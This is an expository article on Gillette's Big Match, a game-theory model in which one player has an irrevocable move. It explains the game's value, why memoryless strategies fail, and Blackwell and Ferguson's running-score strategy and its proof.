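# Gillette's Big Match: how much a player can guarantee with limited public or private memory

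## The rules, the ways of scoring, and what counts as memory

The Big Match is a two-player game that Dean Gillette introduced in 1957. It runs over many stages, and one player has an irrevocable move that fixes his payoff for the rest of the game. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, in *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, describe it as arguably the most basic model of the trade-off between short-term and long-term gains. The rules fit into a table with four entries, but playing well is hard when nobody knows how long the game will last. Since the 1960s, much of the research has been about how much of the past the player with the irrevocable move must remember. A newer question is whether he does worse when his opponent can see what he remembers.

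### The rules

In the Big Match, Player 1 tries to predict Player 2's choices. At every stage, she chooses 0 or 1 and he predicts 0 or 1, and neither sees the other's choice before making their own. He gets one point for a correct prediction and nothing for a wrong one. The first time he predicts 1, the result of that stage also becomes his payoff at every later stage, so he gets a point per stage forever if Player 2 chose 1 and no more points if she chose 0.

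Predicting 0 is therefore his continuing action, C, and predicting 1 is his absorbing action, A. Probability theorists call a state absorbing if a process that enters it never leaves. The table gives Player 1's payoffs, and a star marks a payoff that stays the same from then on.

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **C** (he predicts 0) | 1 | 0 |
| **A** (he predicts 1) | 0* | 1* |

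Suppose she chooses 0 at stage 1 and he chooses C, which gives him a point. At stages 2 and 3 she chooses 1 and he chooses C again, so he gets nothing. At stage 4 he chooses A and she chooses 1, so he scores 1*, and from stage 5 on the players' choices no longer matter. After ten stages he has eight points, one from stage 1 and seven from stages 4 to 10. His average is 0.8, and it approaches 1 as the game continues. If she had chosen 0 at stage 4, he would have had only one point after ten stages, and his average would have approached 0.

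She has to choose 1 to deny him a point when he plays C, but 0 to keep him from scoring with A. He can play A only once, and he has to do so without seeing her choice.

Hansen and his co-authors describe the same game with pebbles. Player 1 hides one or two pebbles and Player 2 guesses how many. This is the ancient Greek and Roman game Odd and Even, except that hiding a single pebble is irrevocable. They score each stage −1 or 1 instead of the table's 0 or 1. To convert their numbers to the ones used here, add 1 and divide by 2.

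### Value and guarantee

The Big Match is a zero-sum game. Player 2 loses whatever Player 1 gains, so she wants to keep his payoff as low as possible. In such games, a player usually benefits from being unpredictable, which she can achieve with a mixed action, meaning that she chooses an action at random with a set probability for each.

A Big Match of one stage shows why. If he plays C for certain, she chooses 1, and if he plays A for certain, she chooses 0, and he gets 0 in both cases. If he plays A with probability p, his expected payoff is p when she chooses 1 and 1 − p when she chooses 0. The smaller of the two is largest at p = 1/2, so he can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by flipping a fair coin. She can also hold him to 1/2 by flipping a fair coin. The most he can guarantee equals the least she can hold him to, and game theorists call this number the value of the game.

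In a game of many stages, a strategy gives a mixed action for every possible course of play so far. The guarantee of a strategy is its worst-case average payoff over all strategies of the opponent. In effect, this allows Player 2 to know Player 1's strategy in advance, though never the outcome of his random draws before she has moved.

### One active state

Gillette built on the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley had introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, the current state and the players' actions determine the payoff and the next state, which may also depend on chance. The Big Match has one active state, which uses the table above, and two others in which the payoff is fixed for ever, at 0 in one and 1 in the other. The running score is not part of the state, so if the game is still active at stage 1,000, the players face the same table as at stage 1.

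An absorbing game is a stochastic game with only one state that play can leave, so the state changes at most once. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025) note in *Playing against a stationary opponent* that these games have long been a testbed for ideas about stochastic games in general.

Because the game has only one active state, until the game is absorbed Player 2 has seen Player 1 play only C, so his past actions tell her nothing. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016), in *The Big Match in Small Space*, can therefore test a strategy of Player 1 against sequences of 0s and 1s fixed before the game starts. A payoff guaranteed against all such sequences is also guaranteed against every opponent who sees only the actions. Since C earns a point exactly when she chooses 0, his average payoff up to absorption is the fraction of 0s in her sequence so far.

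### Four ways of scoring a long game

When the number of stages n is known, the natural score is the average payoff, (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n, where rₜ is the payoff at stage t. The score in a discounted game covers infinitely many stages but gives the early ones more weight:

λ · [r₁ + (1 − λ)r₂ + (1 − λ)²r₃ + …]

The discount rate λ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. In the sample game above, where he won at stage 4, a rate of 0.5 gives a score of 0.625 and a rate of 0.1 gives 0.829. A smaller λ means the players are more patient and gives the frozen payoff more weight. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) gives the value of the Big Match as 1/2 for every n and every λ.

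Player 1's task is harder when the players know only that the game will be long, because he then wants one strategy that does well at every length beyond some point. For a small ε > 0, a strategy is uniform ε-optimal if there is a number N such that in every game of N or more stages it gives him an expected average payoff of at least 1/2 − ε, whatever Player 2 does. He chooses the strategy before the length is fixed, and N may depend on ε but not on Player 2's strategy.

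One can also score an endless game by its running average, which need not converge. Suppose he always plays C, and she chooses 0 for one stage, 1 for the next two, 0 for the next four, 1 for the next eight, and so on in blocks that double in length. The running average then swings for ever between about 1/3 and about 2/3. Its lower limit, 1/3, is the liminf average and its upper limit, 2/3, is the limsup average. According to the 2016 paper by Hansen and colleagues, the liminf suits a game that will stop at some unspecified late stage, where a player wants to be safe whenever that happens, while the limsup rewards the ability to recover from losing streaks of any length.

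A guarantee on the liminf is at least as demanding as one on the limsup. It also differs from uniform ε-optimality, which concerns the expected average at each late stage, while the liminf concerns the worst dips within a single play. For example, under some strategy the running average might collapse at random moments that become rarer but never stop coming. A collapse is unlikely at any given late stage, so the expected average stays high, but every play has a low liminf.

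A strategy is worthless if it guarantees Player 1 no more than 0, the lowest possible payoff. Always playing C is worthless, for example, because Player 2 can always choose 1.

### Player 2 needs only a coin

Player 2 can hold Player 1 to 1/2 under all of these scores by tossing a fair coin at every stage to choose between 0 and 1. If he has not yet played A, her coin gives him 0 or 1 with equal chance, whichever action he takes. If he played A earlier, the coin she tossed at that stage froze his payoff at 0 or 1, again with equal chance. His expected payoff is therefore exactly 1/2 at each stage, and so is the expected value of any average of the stages, discounted or not. In the endless game, his running average tends to 1/2 if he never plays A and to 0 or 1 with equal chance if he does, so his expected score is again 1/2.

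To carry this out, she doesn't need to remember past play or know the current stage number or how long the game will last. Player 1, however, must base his actions on past play to secure a long-run average above 0, as Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman point out in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025). Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that he can get as close to 1/2 as he likes over an open-ended horizon by keeping a running score.

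### What counts as memory

A memory state is a summary of past play. A memory-based strategy consists of two rules. The action rule gives the probability that Player 1 plays A in the current memory state. The update rule gives the next memory state, based on the current one and Player 2's latest choice. For example, a strategy might have two memory states, calm and alert. Player 1 starts in calm, moves to alert whenever Player 2 chooses 1, and returns to calm whenever she chooses 0. He always plays C in calm, and plays A with probability 1/10 in alert.

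Either rule may also use the clock, the number of the current stage. Researchers do not count the clock as memory, so a strategy with a single memory state can still vary from stage to stage. They call a one-state strategy Markov if it uses the clock and stationary if it does not. This convention matters because a player who had to store the stage number would need about 20 bits by stage one million. A strategy with finitely many memory states and no clock is also called a finite automaton, the term Grand-Clément and Vieille use.

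The basic measure of a strategy's memory is the number of states it uses. If that number may grow without limit, every strategy counts as memory-based, because Player 1 can store Player 2's entire sequence of choices. Before stage n there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sequences, which take n − 1 bits to store. The interesting strategies use fewer states than this, either a fixed number, like the two in the example, or a number that grows as the game goes on. Some papers count states and others count bits, where M states need log₂ M bits. If memory updates are random, a bound on the number of states may hold always or only with high probability.

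Updating can be deterministic or probabilistic. In the calm-and-alert example it is deterministic, because her choice determines his next state. Under probabilistic updating, he might toss his own coin after she chooses 1 and become alert only with probability 1/2.

Memory is public if the opponent can see or deduce the current memory state, and private otherwise. Deterministic updating makes memory public even when Player 1 shows her nothing. She knows his plan and his starting state, and she has seen every choice that feeds into the update, so she can work out his current state. Against the calm-and-alert strategy, she can alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Whenever she chooses 1, he is calm, plays C and scores 0. Whenever he is alert, she chooses 0, so if he plays A he gets 0*. After 100 stages the game is still active with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%, and his long-run average goes to 0.

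With probabilistic updating, Player 1 can conceal his memory state if he keeps the random draws private. Concealment can help him even within a single stage. Suppose he tosses a coin beforehand, stores the result, and plans to play A on heads and C on tails. If he hides the coin, Player 2 faces an even mixture and cannot push his expected payoff for that stage below 1/2. If she sees it, she chooses 0 on heads and 1 on tails, and he gets 0 either way. A player with public memory can still protect himself to some extent, because his action rule may use a further random draw that she does not see until both have moved. Hansen and colleagues remark that if his actions also depended only on public randomness, his play would in effect be deterministic, which is not good enough even for rock-paper-scissors.

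Most restrictions on a strategy limit the player who uses it, but public memory lets Player 1 follow the same two rules and gives Player 2 new options. Player 2 can ignore what she sees, so whatever a strategy guarantees with public memory it also guarantees with private memory. The reverse can fail, as the coin toss showed. The 2025 paper describes a practical consequence for strategies that run on computers with backup copies. If the memory must stay private, each copy is another place it could leak from. With a strategy that works with public memory, an opponent who can only read the copies gains nothing, and the machines can correct a corrupted copy by adopting the state that most of them hold.

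### Guarantee under a memory limit

A memory limit restricts which strategies Player 1 can use. The value of the Big Match is 1/2, and it is defined with all strategies allowed, so a memory limit doesn't change it. The limit can, however, lower the most that Player 1 can guarantee. That amount is at most 1/2 for every kind of memory, because Player 2 can toss a fair coin each round, and at least 0, because no payoff is negative.

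## Gillette 1957: the game is solved for known horizons and for discounting, but not without a horizon

Shapley's 1953 model of a stochastic game requires play to end with probability 1, as Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp note in *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* (1966). The simplest way to meet this condition is for the game to stop after each stage with some probability λ. The game then reaches stage t with probability (1 − λ)ᵗ⁻¹, so Player 1's expected total is the discounted score divided by λ. Dividing by a constant doesn't change which strategies are best, so this is the same problem as an endless game with discounting. Shapley proved that every such game has a value and that both players have optimal stationary strategies.

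Gillette dropped the condition in *Stochastic Games with Zero Stop Probabilities* (1957), a chapter in the third volume of *Contributions to the Theory of Games*, edited by Dresher, Tucker and Wolfe (1957). If play never stops, the total payoff can grow without limit, so Gillette used the long-run average payoff instead. In the same volume, Hugh Everett studied endless games that pay nothing until they reach an absorbing state. According to Thuijsman's *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, Everett showed that these games have a value and that players can get as close to it as they like with stationary strategies.

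According to Mertens and Neyman (1982) in *Stochastic games have a value*, Gillette also had results for games with perfect information, where only one player has a real choice in each state, and for irreducible games, where play can always get from any state to any other. They credit the first result to Gillette and to Liggett and Lippman, and the second to Gillette and to Hoffman and Karp.

The Big Match belongs to none of these three classes. Both players choose at the same time, the absorbing states cannot be left, and C earns points before absorption. Vrieze and Thuijsman (1989), in *On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States*, describe it as Gillette's example of a game with long-run average scoring for which it was unclear whether a value existed. Player 2 could hold Player 1 to 1/2 with her coin, but for eleven years nobody knew whether he could guarantee anything close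 to that. But with a known horizon or discount rate, he can guarantee exactly 1/2, and a short calculation gives the strategy.

### A known number of stages

Suppose the game is still active with k stages left, counting the current one, and that he can secure an average of 1/2 over the later k − 1 stages, which is (k − 1)/2 points. His expected total from the current stage on is then as follows.

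| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **C** | 1 + (k − 1)/2 | (k − 1)/2 |
| **A** | 0 | k |

When she chooses 0 rather than 1, he gets one more point if he plays C and k fewer if he plays A. He chooses the probability p of playing A so that these two effects cancel on average, which requires (1 − p) · 1 = p · k. This gives p = 1/(k + 1), and his expected total is then k/2 whatever she does. At the last stage k is 1 and p is 1/2, as in the one-stage game, and working backwards from there proves the formula for every k.

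In a three-stage game, he plays A with probability 1/4 at the first stage, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. The table shows this strategy against an opponent who always chooses 0 and one who always chooses 1.

| When he plays A | Probability | Points if she always chooses 0 | Points if she always chooses 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stage 2 | 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
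| Stage 3 | 3/4 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| Never | 3/4 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/4 | 3 | 0 |

He expects 6/4 = 1.5 points in both cases, an average of 1/2 per stage.

The four outcomes are equally likely, and the same holds for any length. In a game of n stages, the rule 1/(k + 1) amounts to drawing one of n + 1 equally likely tickets before the game, one for each stage and one marked "never". If she chooses 0 at stage s, he gets a point there with each of the n + 1 − s tickets that have him still playing C. If she chooses 1, he gains only with the ticket for stage s, which gives him a point at that stage and every later one, again n + 1 − s points. Either choice therefore adds (n + 1 − s)/(n + 1) to his expected total, which comes to n/2 whatever sequence she plays.

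The strategy needs no memory. It is Markov, because the probability of playing A depends only on the stage number and n. But he must know n, and the strategy does badly if he has it wrong. Suppose he prepares for 99 stages, so each ticket has a 1% chance. If the game ends after nine stages and she has always chosen 1, his expected total is (9 + 8 + … + 1)/100 = 0.45 points, an average of 0.05 per stage. Now suppose he prepares for nine stages and the game lasts 999. If she chooses 0 in the first nine, he plays A in one of them with probability 9/10 and freezes his payoff at 0, so his average is about 0.1 at best.

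### A known discount rate

In the discounted game the future looks the same from every stage, so it makes sense for Player 1 to try a stationary strategy that plays A with a fixed probability p. Thuijsman's survey notes that a player facing a stationary strategy always has a stationary best reply that does not randomise. In the Big Match Player 2 has only two such strategies, always 0 and always 1, so Player 1 can find his guarantee by checking those two.

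Let u be his score against always 0. With probability p he plays A at once and gets nothing for ever. Otherwise he earns a point, which has weight λ, and is back in the same position with the remaining weight of 1 − λ:

u = (1 − p)[λ + (1 − λ)u], so u = λ(1 − p) / [λ + p(1 − λ)].

Let w be his score against always 1. With probability p he plays A and scores 1. Otherwise he earns nothing now and is back in the same position:

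w = p + (1 − p)(1 − λ)w, so w = p / [λ + p(1 − λ)].

Raising p lowers u and raises w, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. That requires λ(1 − p) = p, or

p = λ/(1 + λ).

The denominator is then 2λ/(1 + λ), and both scores are 1/2. Thuijsman, who writes β for 1 − λ, gives this as the player's only optimal stationary strategy.

The two solutions agree. A discount rate of λ corresponds to a game that lasts 1/λ stages on average, and putting k = 1/λ into 1/(k + 1) gives λ/(1 + λ). In both games he loses more from a wrong A the longer the remaining game is, so he plays A less often. He plays it with probability 1/11 at λ = 0.1 and 1/1001 at λ = 0.001.

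The stationary strategy is as sensitive to a wrong λ as the Markov one is to a wrong n. If he plays A with probability 1/11 when the true discount rate is 0.001, then against an opponent who always plays 0 he collects ten points on average before he plays A and nothing afterwards, for a score of about 0.01. If he plays A with probability 1/1001 when the true rate is 0.1, an opponent who always plays 1 also holds him to about 0.01.

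### What goes wrong in the limit

The value of the Big Match is 1/2 no matter how patient the players are. In *Two-Player Stochastic Games I*, Vieille separates this result from the harder question of whether a single strategy is optimal or nearly optimal in every game that is long enough.

No strategy in the Big Match guarantees the full average of 1/2 at two different game lengths. Suppose he plays A with probability p at stage 1 of an n-stage game. If she chooses 0 at that stage and tosses a fair coin at each later one, his expected total is (1 − p)(n + 1)/2, which reaches n/2 only if p is at most 1/(n + 1). If she chooses 1 at stage 1 and then tosses coins, he reaches n/2 only if p is at least 1/(n + 1). To guarantee n/2, he must therefore play A at stage 1 with probability exactly 1/(n + 1), which is different for every n. Without a known horizon, he can at best come close to guaranteeing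 1/2.

The optimal strategies for the n-stage and discounted games do not converge to a good strategy for the game without a horizon. The probability of playing A at the first stage is 1/(n + 1) in the n-stage game and λ/(1 + λ) in the discounted game, so it tends to 0 as n grows or as λ tends to 0. In the limit the player never plays A, which guarantees him only 0, although each of the optimal strategies guarantees him 1/2 in its own game.

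The reason is that his long-run average payoff jumps at p = 0. If p is positive, he eventually plays A with probability 1, so he gets 0 against always 0, however small p is. If p = 0, he never plays A and gets 0 against always 1. Every stationary strategy therefore guarantees him only 0. Discounting avoids this problem because for each positive λ there is a p small enough that he collects enough points before he plays A.

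Renault presents David Blackwell's 1962 theorem that, when there is only one player, a single stationary strategy is optimal for all small enough discount rates. In the Big Match, by contrast, Player 1's optimal strategy keeps changing however small the discount rate λ becomes.

### Why every Markov strategy is worthless

A Markov strategy can depend on the stage number, so Player 1 can lower the probability of A over time. However, no rate of decline is both slow enough to threaten Player 2 and fast enough to protect him. Let pₜ be the probability that he plays A at stage t if he has not played it earlier. Player 2 knows these probabilities, and her reply depends on whether p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite or finite.

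If the sum is infinite, he plays A at some stage with probability 1. She can respond by always choosing 0, so his payoff freezes at 0 once he plays A, and his average tends to 0. For example, if pₜ = 1/(t + 1), he is still playing C after t stages with probability 1/(t + 1), and his expected average over 1,000 stages against always 0 is about 0.0065.

If the sum is finite, the part of it that lies beyond stage N becomes as small as she likes when N is large. For any ε > 0, she picks an N for which that remainder is at most ε. She chooses 0 up to stage N and 1 at every later stage. Play can then go in three ways:

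- He plays A by stage N, and his payoff freezes at 0.
- He plays A after stage N, and his payoff freezes at 1. The probability of this is at most ε.
- He never plays A. He has at most N points from the first N stages and earns nothing afterwards, so his average tends to 0.

His expected long-run average is therefore at most ε. For example, let pₜ = 1/(t + 1)². Then the probability that he never plays A is exactly 1/2. Suppose she chooses 0 for 99 stages and 1 from then on. He plays A in the first 99 stages with probability 0.495 and later with probability 0.005. His expected long-run average is 0.005, and she could have made it smaller by waiting longer.

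In both cases the running average converges with probability 1, so the result is the same for the liminf, the limsup and the expected average in long finite games. Drawing the stopping stage in secret before the game doesn't help him either. Such a lottery is equivalent to a Markov strategy, because it also fixes the probability of each stopping stage in advance.

Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002), in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, cover both cases with one argument. For every Markov strategy, the probability, as seen from the start of the game, that he first plays A after stage n tends to 0 as n grows, because either he has almost certainly played A already or he probably never will. She plays 0 until this probability is below ε and then switches to 1. Nothing she does affects these probabilities, so she can calculate when to switch before the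 game begins. Strategies with a fixed, finite number of memory states and no clock are worthless too. In 2025, Hansen and colleagues proved the same for any fixed number of publicly visible memory states, even with a clock.

Another game in the 2002 paper is the Big Match with one entry changed. If he plays A and she chooses 0, he gets nothing for that stage, but the game continues. This raises the value from 1/2 to 1, and playing A with probability 1/t at stage t is exactly optimal. If she chooses 1 in a lasting share of the stages, he eventually plays A against a 1 and scores 1 for ever. If she almost always chooses 0, he almost always plays C and earns a point each time. This strategy needs a clock but no memory. It fails in the Big Match because A is final there even when she chooses 0.

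These results left what Thuijsman calls an apparent gap. With Markov strategies, Player 1 could guarantee only 0, while Player 2 could hold him to 1/2 but no lower. To guarantee more, Player 1 had to use Player 2's earlier actions, and there is a plausible argument that this cannot help.

### The sunk-cost argument

A cost is sunk if no later decision can recover it, and the standard advice is to ignore such costs. Hansen and colleagues describe how this principle seems to settle the Big Match. The payoff table stays the same while the game is active, and points already scored don't affect the average of an endless game. The maximizing player therefore always faces the same problem he had at the start, so the best way to continue cannot depend on his opponent's earlier choices. A Markov strategy, which ignores those choices, should then do as well as any other. Since all Markov strategies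 are worthless, every strategy must be worthless.

Blackwell and Ferguson showed in 1968 that the conclusion is false. The game ahead is indeed always the same, but the argument also relies on the mistaken assumption that there is a best way to continue.

The reasoning is sound when a best strategy exists. In the three-stage game, Player 1 can ignore the past because 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 are the best probabilities whatever has happened. For endless games, Flesch and colleagues proved in a 2002 paper that a player who has an exactly optimal strategy also has an exactly optimal Markov strategy. Player 1 has no exactly optimal strategy in the Big Match, because the theorem would then give him a Markov strategy that guarantees 1/2, and Markov strategies guarantee 0. He only has strategies that come within ε of 1/2. The theorem does not extend to these, and Flesch and colleagues use the Big Match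 as the counterexample.

To see why near-optimal strategies are different, suppose he takes the sunk-cost advice literally, forgetting the past and starting a new near-optimal strategy at every stage. Restarting once loses him little, because the new strategy guarantees nearly 1/2 from then on. But if he restarts at every stage, he plays only the first move of each strategy.

If he restarts the same strategy at each stage, he always plays A with the same probability, and this stationary strategy guarantees only 0. He could instead start a better strategy at each stage, one within ε of the value, with ε shrinking from stage to stage. Such a strategy can open with A with probability p at most 2ε, because she can choose 0 at the first stage and toss coins afterwards, which leaves him with (1 − p)/2. If the ε's shrink quickly, the probabilities of A have a finite sum, so she can wait until he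 is unlikely to play A again and then choose 1 for ever. Unless he does play A, he earns nothing from then on, although his position is worth 1/2 at every stage. If the ε's shrink slowly, the sum may be infinite, but the strategy is still Markov and still guarantees only 0.

He therefore has to follow a single plan throughout, and that plan has to depend on her earlier choices. Her reply to a Markov strategy relied on finding a stage N after which he was unlikely to play A, whatever she did. If choosing 1 makes him more likely to play A later, she may never find such a stage. He doesn't use her earlier choices to track the points he has already scored or to predict her, since she may change her habits at any time.

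## Blackwell and Ferguson 1968: near-optimal play by keeping a running score

David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a plan of this kind in 1968, in a five-page paper also called *The Big Match*. Player 1 keeps a score m, which is the number of times Player 2 has chosen 0 so far minus the number of times she has chosen 1. Before the game he picks a whole number M. At every stage until he stops, he plays A with probability

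1/(m + M + 1)²

and C otherwise. After each stage he adds 1 to m if she chose 0 and subtracts 1 if she chose 1.

The score starts at 0, so on the first move he plays A with probability 1/(M + 1)². When m falls to −M the formula gives 1, so he is certain to play A and never falls more than M behind. With M = 2 the probabilities are as follows.

| Score m | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
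| Probability of A | 1 | 1/4 | 1/9 | 1/16 | 1/25 | 1/36 | 1/100 |

Suppose she chooses 0 once and then 1 at every later stage. He plays A with probability 1/9 at stage 1, 1/16 at stage 2, 1/9 at stage 3, 1/4 at stage 4 and 1 at stage 5. With probability 1/9 he stops at once and gets 0 for ever. Otherwise he stops at one of stages 2 to 5, when she is choosing 1, and gets 1 for ever.

In this strategy, the past history affects what he does next only through the difference between two counts. The order of her choices doesn't matter, and neither does the number of stages played. Flesch and colleagues still call the strategy rather complex and point out that he has to use the whole past history.

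### Why he reacts this way

He rarely plays A while he is earning points, and plays it often when she has been choosing 1. Renault explains this by the risks each player takes. If she has mostly chosen 0, he has been collecting points with C, and playing A could leave him with a final payoff of 0. If she has mostly chosen 1, he has earned little, but she has taken a large risk, because he would have scored 1 for ever by playing A at any stage where she chose 1.

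Markov strategies lack this link. In the previous section's example, a player played A with probability 1/(t + 1)² at stage t, his opponent chose 0 for 99 stages and 1 from then on, and his long-run average was 0.005. With M = 1, a player who keeps score has the same probabilities for as long as she chooses 0, so he too plays A in the first 99 stages with probability 0.495. From stage 100, each 1 lowers his score by one, and his probability of playing A rises from 1/10,201 to 1 by stage 200 at the latest. If he gets through the first 99 stages, he is therefore certain to play A against a 1, so his long-run average is 0.505.

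The score doesn't predict her next choice, though, because she knows the rule and can switch to 0 just when A has become likely. Alternating 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on brought the calm-and-alert player of the first section down to 0, and she can try it here too. With M = 2, he plays A with probability 1/9 whenever she chooses 1 and with probability 1/4 whenever she chooses 0, so he is again more likely to stop at the wrong moment. But in each pair of stages he stops against a 1 with probability 1/9 and against a 0 with probability 8/9 · 1/4 = 2/9. He therefore still stops at the right moment one time in three, and his long-run average is 1/3.

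With M = 9 the two probabilities are 1/100 and 1/81, which are nearly equal, and his long-run average is 0.45. Each of her choices moves the score by only one, which barely changes his probability of playing A when M is large. For the calm-and-alert player, a single choice changed that probability from 0 to 1/10.

### Some opponents

If M = 1 and she chooses 1 and then 0, he plays A at the first stage with probability 1/4 and gets 1 forever. If he doesn't play A then, his score is −1, so he is certain to play A at the second stage, when she chooses 0, and he gets 0 forever. His expected long-run average is therefore 1/4.

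If she always chooses 0, he goes on playing C for ever with probability

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16) · …

Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², so most of the terms in the product cancel. After the factor for k = n the product is (n + 1)/(2n), which tends to 1/2. So with probability 1/2 he never plays A and earns a point at every stage, and with probability 1/2 he gets stuck at 0. His expected long-run average is 1/2, twice what he gets against "1, then 0".

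The table gives his long-run average against these and some other opponents.

| Player 2's play | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 9/10 |
| A fair coin at each stage | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| 1 for M stages, then 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.45 |

The last two rows agree in every column, and their entries equal M/(2(M + 1)). No opponent can do better against him than that.

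### Proof of the guarantee

The counter k = m + M + 1 is easier to work with. He plays A with probability 1/k², so he plays it for certain when k = 1. The counter starts at M + 1, goes up by one when she chooses 0 and down by one when she chooses 1. The proof has one part for plays in which he never stops and another for plays in which he does.

If he never plays A, the counter never falls below 1, so her 1s never outnumber her 0s by more than M. After t stages she must have chosen 0 at least (t − M)/2 times. Each 0 earns him a point, so his average is at least 1/2 − M/(2t), which tends to 1/2. To keep his long-run average below 1/2, she would have to push the counter down to the level at which he stops.

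For the other part, let his prospect be 1/2 − 1/(2k) while he is still playing C, 1 once he has played A against a 1, and 0 once he has played A against a 0. Whatever she chooses at a stage, his expected prospect after it is at least as high as his prospect before it.

When k = 10, the prospect is 0.45 and he plays A with probability 0.01. If she chooses 0, he gets 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise moves to k = 11, where the prospect is 5/11. The expected prospect is 0.99 · 5/11 = 0.45. If she chooses 1, he gets 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise moves to k = 9, where the prospect is 4/9. The expected prospect is 0.01 + 0.99 · 4/9 = 0.45.

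The same calculation works for every k of 2 or more. The prospect 1/2 − 1/(2k) equals (k − 1)/(2k), and the two cases are:

- She chooses 0: (1 − 1/k²) · k/(2(k + 1)) = (k − 1)/(2k).
- She chooses 1: 1/k² + (1 − 1/k²) · (k − 2)/(2(k − 1)) = (2 + (k + 1)(k − 2))/(2k²) = (k − 1)/(2k).

At k = 1 the prospect is 0 and he plays A for certain. He then ends with 0 or 1, so the expected prospect cannot fall in this case either.

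His expected prospect therefore never drops below its starting value, which is 1/2 − 1/(2(M + 1)), or M/(2(M + 1)). Now let q₁ be the probability that he ever plays A against a 1, and q₀ the probability that he ever plays it against a 0. In the remaining cases his prospect is always below 1/2. This gives

q₁ + (1 − q₀ − q₁)/2 ≥ M/(2(M + 1)),

or, after rearranging, q₀ − q₁ ≤ 1/(M + 1). She can make him stop at the wrong moment more often than at the right one, but the difference between the two probabilities is at most 1/(M + 1).

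His long-run average is 1 with probability q₁, 0 with probability q₀, and at least 1/2 otherwise. Its expected value is therefore at least the left-hand side of the inequality, which is at least M/(2(M + 1)). This bound is 0.49 for M = 49 and 0.499 for M = 499.

Renault proves the same bound by induction on the number of stages, against a fixed sequence of choices. Following the prospect forward uses the same sums and also shows directly that an opponent gains nothing by reacting during play. *A note on “Big-Match”* (Coulomb, 1997) gives another proof that the game has a value, also in five pages. Coulomb describes the proof in the abstract as very simple.

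Player 1 can thus guarantee any number below 1/2 in the endless game, while Player 2 can hold him to 1/2 by flipping her coin. The long-run value is therefore 1/2, the same as in games of known length and in discounted games. This settled the question Gillette had raised with his example eleven years earlier.

### Where the square comes from

The formula 1/k² looks arbitrary, but one can derive it. Suppose Player 1 wants a rule under which her choice never changes his expected prospect. Write v(k) for the prospect at counter k and p(k) for the probability of A, and let him stop for certain at k = 1, so that v(1) = 0. Her two choices then give two equations:

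v(k) = (1 − p(k)) · v(k + 1) and v(k) = p(k) + (1 − p(k)) · v(k − 1).

The second equation is the same as 1 − v(k) = (1 − p(k)) · (1 − v(k − 1)). Eliminating p(k) between the two leaves

v(k + 1) · (1 − v(k)) = v(k) · (1 − v(k − 1)).

So the product on the left has the same value, c, at every k. Because v(1) = 0, c equals v(2), and each later prospect is v(k + 1) = c/(1 − v(k)).

If c is 1/4, the prospects are 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, rising towards 1/2. If c is smaller, they level off below 1/2, so he loses a fixed amount however high he sets M. If c is larger, they rise past 1/2, which is impossible because she can always hold him to 1/2 with her coin. That leaves c = 1/4, which gives v(k) = (k − 1)/(2k) and, from the first equation, p(k) = 1/k².

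Other formulas also work, because he does not have to make her exactly indifferent. Thuijsman's description of the 1968 strategy gives A probability ε²(1 − ε)^m when the score is positive and ε² when it is zero or negative. With ε = 0.1, this strategy starts by playing A with probability 1/100, as the square rule does with M = 9. If she always chooses 0, he gets stuck at 0 with probability at most 1/10 under either rule. The rules differ more if she keeps choosing 1, because he then stops by the tenth stage under the square rule, whereas under Thuijsman's formula he plays A with probability 1/100 each time and takes 100 stages on average.

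### The endless game and long finite games

Blackwell and Ferguson's result concerned the endless game. Thuijsman states it as a guarantee on the liminf average, taking the liminf of the running average in each play and then the expected value over plays. Flesch and colleagues instead take the expected average at each stage and then the liminf of those numbers. Thuijsman's version is harder for Player 1 to guarantee because, by Fatou's lemma, it never gives a higher number. The proof above covers Thuijsman's version, since it bounds the running average within each play.

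A guarantee for the endless game does not automatically carry over to long finite games, as the first section explained. Here it does, because the same strategy also satisfies an explicit bound at every length. Renault shows that in a game of T stages his expected average is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T).

The proof compares his real payoffs with fictitious payoffs of 1/2 for every stage before he plays A, and 0 or 1 for every stage from then on. By the argument about prospects, the expected fictitious payoff is at least M/(2(M + 1)) at every stage. His real payoffs can fall short of the fictitious ones only during the stages when he plays C. In those stages her 1s outnumber her 0s by at most M, so the total shortfall is at most M/2. Averaged over T stages, this is at most M/(2T), which is the second term.

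With M = 9, the bound is 0.405 for a game of 100 stages and about 0.4496 for a game of 10,000. The strategies of the previous section did well only at the length they were designed for. A player who keeps score doesn't need to know the length, but at every length he guarantees less than he could if he knew it. If he knew that the game had 100 stages, he could guarantee 1/2.

The bound is zero or negative in games of M + 1 stages or fewer. A higher M brings the long-run guarantee closer to 1/2, but he then tolerates a longer losing streak before he is certain to act. To come within ε of 1/2 in every sufficiently long game, he can take M = 1/ε − 1. The first loss is then ε/2, and the second is at most ε/2 once T reaches M/ε. For ε = 0.05, this means M = 19 and 380 stages. For ε = 0.01, it means M = 99 and 9,900 stages, about 26 times as many.

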